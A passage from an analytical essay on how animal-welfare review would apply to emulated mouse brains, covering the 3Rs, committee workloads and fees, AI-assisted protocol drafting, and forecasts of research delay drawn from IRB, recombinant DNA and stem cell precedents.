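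Sandberg's principle of analogy would help with familiar procedures, because the committee could give an emulated foot shock the same category as a real one. It wouldn't help much with experiments that nobody can do on a live mouse, such as doubling the strength of every inhibitory connection in the brain. European authorities would also have to weigh the uncertain harm of such an experiment against its expected benefits. Hajosi and Grimm (2025) write in *Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* that these authorities have only sparse and often incomplete guidance on how to do that, even for live animals.

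Committees already review work outside their members' fields. UCSF's *Tips for Faster Approval* tells scientists to write in plain language because the reviewers may be clinicians, veterinarians or non-scientists. But the veterinarian knows what surgery will do to a mouse, and the committee might have nobody who knows what a change to a brain model would do to the emulation. Most of the few hundred specialists who could tell would be applying for approval themselves or competing with applicants.

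Committees would also need a new way to count subjects. Suppose a laboratory scans one mouse, makes 1,000 copies and runs each copy five times. The regulator could count one brain, 1,000 copies or 5,000 runs. Laboratories could easily evade a limit on copies by resetting one copy and running it again, while a limit on runs would encourage fewer but longer runs. Hours of simulated time at each level of severity would probably be the hardest measure to game, and software could add them up. Most of the expense would come from getting regulators to agree on the measure, especially if they wanted to compare the total with the number of live mice.

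### Experiments that finish before the committee meets

An emulation's speed is limited. The cortex model in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) advances a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and each step has to finish before the next can start. One simulated second therefore takes 10,000 steps in a row, and adding computers does little to speed them up. But a laboratory with more computers can run more copies at the same time. It could test 100 versions of an experiment overnight and want to try something different in the morning.

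A new experiment might need a protocol amendment. Montana State University's *Protocol Review Process* classifies amendments as minor or significant, and it would be hard to say which label fits a change to one number in a brain model. At WashU in fiscal 2026, changes that a veterinarian could clear took 5.5 days, while those that went to a committee member or the full committee took 29. A team that alternated one-day experiments with 29-day amendments would spend 29 of every 30 days waiting.

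Review fees could also add up. UT Austin's *IACUC Review Procedures* lists a fee of $1,700 for the full committee's initial review of an outside organisation's animal work and $700 for each major change. At those prices, ten major changes would cost about four times as much as the initial review.

Committees could avoid most of this by approving a range of experiments in advance. A protocol might allow any foot shock up to a certain strength, for up to 500 simulated hours, on any version of the model that met certain conditions. Software could enforce those limits, and the team would go back to the committee only if it wanted to exceed them. But the committee would be approving experiments nobody had thought of yet, so it would have less chance to notice a bad one.

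### The 3Rs in a simulated mouse study

Suppose the neuroscientist with the twenty mice builds an emulation of a whole mouse brain with a simulated body. The original mouse learned to avoid one side of a box after a few mild foot shocks there. She wants to know whether the emulation learns this in the same way, and a committee asks her to apply the 3Rs.

**Replacement.** The British Medical Research Council's *3Rs* page lists computer modelling among "absolute replacements", methods that don't involve animals at any point. Her emulation doesn't qualify, because she recorded from a live mouse and killed it to build the model. The emulation might replace many live mice in later experiments, but if it is protected too, the committee would also ask whether a simpler model would do. A simpler model would be enough for some questions. For example, scientists can use a simulated mouse cortex to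 study how seizures spread, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. But her experiment tests whether the whole emulation behaves like the original mouse, so she can't run it on a simpler model.

**Reduction.** Real neurons are somewhat random, so she has included randomness in the model, and it doesn't learn the same thing on every run. If it avoids the shocks in a share *p* of *n* runs, the standard error of that share is

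√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If an emulation learns a task in about half of its runs, a researcher estimating that rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 2.5 with 400. The principle of reduction favours 20 runs, but she may need 400 to tell whether the emulation learns as reliably as it should. If she is also unsure about eight of the model's settings and tries two values for each, she has 256 versions to test, which takes 5,120 runs at 20 per version.

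More runs would make her more certain about this one mouse but wouldn't show how other mice learn. She would have to scan, and therefore kill, more mice to find that out.

She can still avoid some runs. If the emulation doesn't learn to avoid the shocks in any of the first 20 runs, it is clearly wrong and she can stop. She could also train one copy, save it, and start each later memory test from the saved version, so that only one copy gets the shocks. But those tests would show how reliably the emulation remembers, not how reliably it learns.

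**Refinement.** She could end each run as soon as the emulation has chosen a side, which would leave the model unchanged. She could also use a weaker shock, but then she could compare the result with the original mouse's behaviour only if that mouse had received the same shock. Switching off the pain pathway would ruin the experiment, because the mouse learns to stay away by feeling pain. Without pain, the emulation would fail to learn even if she had copied the brain perfectly.

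As a compromise, she could use the altered model while she checks that the body moves properly and the software doesn't crash, and switch the pain pathway back on only for the final runs. If she were studying vision instead, she might do a few runs with the pathway on to check that it made no difference, then leave it off. Tests of an emulation's accuracy are harder to refine than studies of something unrelated to pain. Zanichelli and colleagues want these tests to include responses to controlled disturbances as well as ordinary behaviour, and some of those disturbances might hurt.

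### Whether AI could shorten drafting and review

The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) recommends using technology, including AI, to make compliance simpler wherever possible. Its seven options for animal research cover simpler tasks than reviewing protocols, such as coordinating the agencies, moving applications online and updating the main guide to laboratory animal care, last revised in 2011. None proposes using AI to review protocols. NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare has issued more than 150 guidance documents, which institutions often treat as compulsory. It also asks each institution for a description of its animal programme, which typically runs to at least 20 pages, compared with about two for similar federal offices.

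A regulator starting from scratch with emulations could avoid much of this with a short online form. It could also follow the National Academies' advice to match oversight to risk, for instance by exempting simple fly models and giving a mouse emulation full review.

Animal researchers already have a common form that AI could help them fill in. *New Universal Protocol Template for IACUC Submissions* (Cobb, 2025) describes this form, which covers all the federal requirements for a protocol. Emulation protocols should be particularly easy to draft automatically because the experiment already exists as code. A program could read the code and list every stimulus, the length of each run and the number of copies. It would be less useful for explaining why the experiment was worth doing.

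AI drafts can also create more work. Ohio University's *Guidance on Use of AI for the IRB Submission Process*, which concerns research on people, warns that scientists who use AI to answer a form one question at a time often describe different procedures in different parts of the form. Taking all the answers from the same code would help prevent these inconsistencies.

*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* describes a 2025 University of Pittsburgh test in which OpenAI and Gemini models checked IACUC protocols for common errors before people reviewed them. On average, at least 80% of the problems the models flagged were real, but this figure doesn't measure how many they missed. The models had trouble with information in tables, including whether scientists had put their experiments in the right pain category. Newer models would probably read the tables better,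 but that wouldn't help them assign an emulation to a pain category, because nobody knows which one it belongs in.

In *Generative AI in animals in science* (2026), Britain's Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government, thought AI might check applications against a list of criteria, find similar past projects or draft a first harm-benefit analysis, but it endorsed none of these uses. It noted that review bodies at many institutions reported high workloads. It also worried about invented references, leaks of sensitive information and public trust, and pointed out that Britain had no clear rules for using AI in this work.

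There is more agreement that people should make the final decision. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) call ethics approval currently the most human-centred part of biomedical research. They think future AI might speed up some intellectual tasks as much as 100-fold, but even in their most advanced scenario, people check and sign off the AI's application documents. If AI made everything else faster, waiting for that sign-off would take up a growing share of a project. A protocol AI drafted in ten minutes could still wait weeks for a monthly meeting, unless the committee let a designated reviewer approve it sooner.

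## How large a slowdown does the animal record predict?

If regulators treated emulated mice the way they treat live ones, a ten-year research programme would probably finish between two and 15 months late. The same programme could take 50 years if researchers needed separate permission for every two-week experiment, even with the same standards and approval times.

### Three forecasts

These forecasts compare emulation research under welfare oversight with the same research under no oversight at all. They rest on four assumptions:

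- Scientists would spend about as long on paperwork for emulations as American scientists spend on paperwork for live animals. Nobody has tested this, and the true figure could be higher or lower.
- All of the programme's work needs review, and researchers do its tasks one after another.
- Researchers can do nothing useful while they wait for approval.
- Oversight never saves time, for example by catching a badly designed experiment.

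The last three probably make the forecasts too high.

In the light case, oversight takes some of a scientist's working hours but never makes her wait. American animal rules probably reduce active research from 60% of a scientist's research time to 55–59%, so the same work takes about 2–9% longer. The survey evidence supports the low end of this range.

The licensing case adds an eight-week wait, the European Union's normal limit, for each five-year authorisation. This adds about 3% to the programme's length, bringing the total slowdown to 5–12%.

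A ban has no percentage slowdown, because the work stops or moves. Metzinger's proposed moratorium, for example, would last until 2050. If every country obeyed it, a project that was ready to start in 2030 would start 20 years late. If one country ignored it and had the same brain data, researchers there might produce the results on time.

The table shows how many months the light and licensing cases would add to a ten-year programme, depending on how much of its work needs review.

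| Case | 10% of work reviewed | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 1 point of research time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Light, 5 points | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Licensing, 1 point | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Licensing, 5 points | 1.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 14.6 |

The licensing rows are based on two eight-week waits in ten years. A team that applied for its second authorisation early enough, before the first ran out, would avoid one of them. The waits are also scaled down in proportion to the share of work under review. In reality, a team would wait the full eight weeks even if only a tenth of its work needed approval, but it could do the rest in the meantime.

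The share of a project's work under review would probably grow as the project matured. A team still collecting brain data would have little new paperwork, while one testing a finished mouse emulation might need approval for almost everything it did.

Regulators could reduce the share by matching review to risk. The National Academies give the example of research on people, where review boards sort studies into exempt, expedited and full review. Mouse experiments with the pain pathway switched off might likewise get a quicker review than those that could cause pain.

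### How often researchers have to ask

If an experiment on an emulation takes two weeks and needs its own eight-week approval, it takes ten weeks in total, five times as long as it would without review. Without review, a five-year programme could run 130 such experiments one after another. If one approval covers them all, the programme takes 268 weeks instead of 260. If each experiment needs its own approval, the programme takes 25 years, including 20 years of waiting for approvals.

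Faster approvals would help little. If the authority halved the wait to four weeks, each experiment would still take three times as long as it would with no wait. To cut the delay to the 3% that a single approval for the whole programme adds, the authority would have to approve each experiment in about ten hours.

The team could avoid some of the waiting by applying early. But to keep working without a break, it would have to apply for each experiment before seeing the results of the previous four. That is easy for a planned series, such as running the same memory test at 20 different settings. It doesn't work when the next experiment depends on the last result. If a share *q* of experiments depends on the last result in this way, and the team applies early for the rest, the average experiment takes

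2 + 8*q* weeks

If *q* is a quarter, the average is four weeks, so the programme takes twice as long as it would without review.

The team could also avoid approval delays by applying in advance for every experiment it might want to do, but this would raise its compliance costs. If each result could lead to any of three next steps, covering a single experiment four steps ahead would take 81 applications.

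Animal rules don't work this way, because one approval normally covers years of work. The animal record therefore gives no reason to expect the fivefold delay, but the delay is a risk if emulation rules depart from the animal model. Institutions can also make each approval cover less work without any change in the law. COGR's *2018 Animal Research Survey Report* says that several institutions checked on approved research through annual renewals that the law didn't require. COGR advised them to look for other ways to do this.

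Amendments can have a similar effect. An average protocol at Washington University in St. Louis was amended nearly three times a year. If each amendment had stopped all work for 29 days, research would have taken about 24% longer. The actual delay was much smaller, because scientists could normally continue work that was already approved. Emulation researchers might not be able to do that if their approval covered only one exact version of a model that they changed every week.

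### What other research rules suggest

No study with a comparison group has measured how much the rules on animal research slow it down, so it helps to check the forecasts against the effects of other kinds of research rules.

Institutional review boards, which oversee research on human subjects, work much like IACUCs. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) tracked one study on improving health care as it went through review at 14 sites. The investigators at each site took an average of 45 days to submit the study, and the boards took 14 days to approve it. The total, just over eight weeks, is about the same as in the licensing case.

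Three quarters of this time passed before the board received an application, so the board's records would not show it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and different readings of the regulations may explain the slow submissions. Rules for emulations would be new, so scientists might have even more trouble working out what to submit. But some investigators may just have been busy, and the study had no comparison group of sites that could start without review.

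Approval has taken much longer for other research on people. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, cites a study in which a central board approved research at several sites a median of 216 days after the first planning call. A wait that long would lengthen a five-year project by up to 12%. Pearce, a critic of the boards, was answering Min-Fu Tsan, who had argued there was no evidence that they delay clinical trials.

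Pearce's best evidence is a project called Real-Time IRB, which showed that boards can work much faster by cutting the time they took from 63 days to 18.8. The 44 days saved would be up to 2.4% of a five-year project or 12% of a one-year trial. But the project doesn't show that the researchers were otherwise ready to start. Even if Pearce is right that boards are needlessly slow, Tsan could still be right that some trials would have started no earlier without the boards.

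The record for simple studies therefore supports the licensing case, but the record for research at several sites suggests a larger delay. The multi-site record is relevant to emulation because many laboratories could run copies of the same mouse. In Patel and colleagues' study, 13 of the 14 boards reviewed the project independently. The United States now requires a single board for many federally funded studies with several sites, but Pearce cites later research showing that this often moved the work elsewhere or even increased it.

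**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. About 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on terms for resuming the experiments (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976 (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*).

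Harvard and MIT then paused some of the work again while a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the risks. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that the city eventually let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. By about 1982 NIH had relaxed most of the national rules and left what remained to local institutions.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist, served on the NIH committee that oversaw this research. In the foreword to a later memoir by Fredrickson, who had been NIH's director at the time, Walters wrote that Asilomar and the committee had probably set the field back by two or three years at most. If the field lost two or three of the eight years from 1974 to 1982, research in that period took 33–60% longer than it otherwise would have, a far larger slowdown than in the licensing case.

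This is one expert's upper estimate, and he had no comparison group. It also includes the effects of a voluntary halt and strict laboratory safety requirements, so paperwork caused only part of the delay. But recombinant DNA was a young field facing a risk nobody could measure, so it resembles emulation more than today's mouse research does.

Walters thought the biggest problem with the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines was that they had no clear process for revision, so a proposal to change a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Fredrickson added that the strict early rules had made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Emulation rules could likewise make it harder to learn whether emulations feel pain, if scientists needed to run potentially painful experiments to find out. They might also be harder to relax, because experience eventually suggested that recombinant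 DNA posed no unique dangers, but nobody knows what evidence would show that an emulated mouse isn't suffering.

**Stem cells.** The 2001 limits on American funding for human embryonic stem cell research offer the best-designed test of the three. Furman and colleagues estimated an overall shortfall of 35–40%, but its size changed greatly over time.

| Period | American output compared with what they expected |
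|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower on average |

By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish the gap in American research output from zero. If every year counts equally, the United States lost nearly three years' worth of expected output in seven years. Because the study compared American research with research elsewhere, some of that loss may reflect faster growth abroad rather than less work at home.

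*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of the papers, the same as their share of research on RNA interference.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, but researchers worldwide published only 42 papers on these cells in the field's first five years, so a slow start hardly affects the decade's total. Whether the lag matters depends on the goal. A patient waiting for a treatment in 2030 might not notice it, but people who want emulation to arrive before other advanced AI could care a great deal about losing three years at the start.

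American scientists recovered partly by finding non-federal money. Harvard's stem cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from federally funded research. Less prestigious universities did not fully recover. Several states also began to fund the research, and work became concentrated in those states.

Vakili and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on what stricter national limits do. Ten countries with tight restrictions, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced only 11% of the research on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell research. Their share of embryonic research was about 60% lower than one would expect from their other work. Some of these countries still allowed research on existing cells, which helps explain why they produced any. Countries with flexible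 rules produced 54% of the embryonic research, compared with 43% of other stem cell research, which suggests that much of the work moved rather than disappeared.

The stem cell record therefore points to a much larger effect than the light or licensing case, but it concerns missing funding and forbidden research. It is weak evidence for the effect of rules that only require scientists to fill in a form before doing their experiments.

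### Is oversight cheap because animal research grew?

The optimistic reading is that animal research became an enormous enterprise under these rules, so similar rules wouldn't slow brain emulation much. Laboratories in the EU and Norway still used about 8 million animals in 2023, and few scientists would say that biology has stopped advancing since the 1980s.

Growth alone is weak evidence that rules haven't slowed a field, because it can easily hide a slowdown. A field whose output doubles every ten years grows by about 7% a year. If new rules made all its work take 9% longer, 15 months of normal growth would make up the difference, and the field would look healthy throughout. Anthrax research, for example, expanded after the American security laws of 2001 and 2002 even though it produced far fewer papers per dollar.

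Comparisons with less regulated research provide better evidence that oversight slows research only slightly. Protecting octopuses did not visibly slow European research on them, and stricter safety rules had no clear effect on the output of Californian chemistry laboratories. Neither result rules out a slowdown of a few per cent, but both make it unlikely that ordinary oversight cuts research in half.

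### Would emulation have it worse?

The first argument for the pessimistic reading is that rules accumulate. COGR counts 270 regulations and policies affecting American federal research that agencies have adopted or substantially changed since 1991, 62% of them between 2014 and 2024. Nobody did much to coordinate them. In 2016 Congress ordered the White House budget office to set up a board to help harmonise research rules, but the office never did, and its authority to do so expired in 2021.

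However, administrative work hasn't grown in proportion to the number of rules. Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, reports that new and changed rules increased by 172% between 2013 and 2023. But the share of research time that scientists spent on administrative requirements rose by only two percentage points between the 2012 and 2018 surveys, enough to make the same research take about 4% longer. Many of the new rules came after the last survey, so the burden may have grown since.

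Animal rules probably contributed, since scientists in the 2018 survey ranked IACUC requirements as their highest priority for change. But rules can also become lighter. NIH has already saved some committee staff time, and it plans to survey administrators again and keep meeting other agencies twice a year to coordinate requirements. It also relaxed its recombinant DNA rules within a decade. For emulation, it is reasonable to allow for some growth in the burden. If the burden doubled from 5 to 10 percentage points of research time, a ten-year programme would take two years longer even without any waiting.

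Another worry is that the record mostly describes scientists who kept doing animal research. Schneider and colleagues surveyed scientists who already had federal grants, so the survey missed anyone who had given up on animal research or never started it. A quarter of respondents said they had become less likely to apply for federal grants, although low success rates discouraged them as well as paperwork. Of the roughly 6,100 comments about scientists' biggest frustrations, more than 600 mentioned animal rules, even though only a quarter of respondents had to deal with them.

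Oversight could slow a field as much by driving researchers away as by taking up their time. If 5% of researchers left and nobody replaced them, the rest would need about 5% longer to do the same work, a slowdown as large as the low end of the licensing case. There is no good estimate of how many researchers animal rules have driven away. Octopus research attracted many newcomers after Europe regulated it, which suggests that losses on this scale aren't inevitable.

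The strongest reason for pessimism is that the emulation field is small. Animal research can lose a few laboratories without stopping, but fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and some may be the only ones who can do a particular job. Stem cell researchers backed by rich universities recovered best after 2001. Emulation teams without large donors might resemble the laboratories that never fully caught up.

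Reviewing emulations would also take specialists away from building them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison used the equivalent of about ten full-time staff to review its animal research in 1995. If overseeing emulations worldwide took ten full-time specialists, it would occupy 2% of the field. Laboratories could reduce that number by sharing a committee, but then delays at that committee could hold up all of them.
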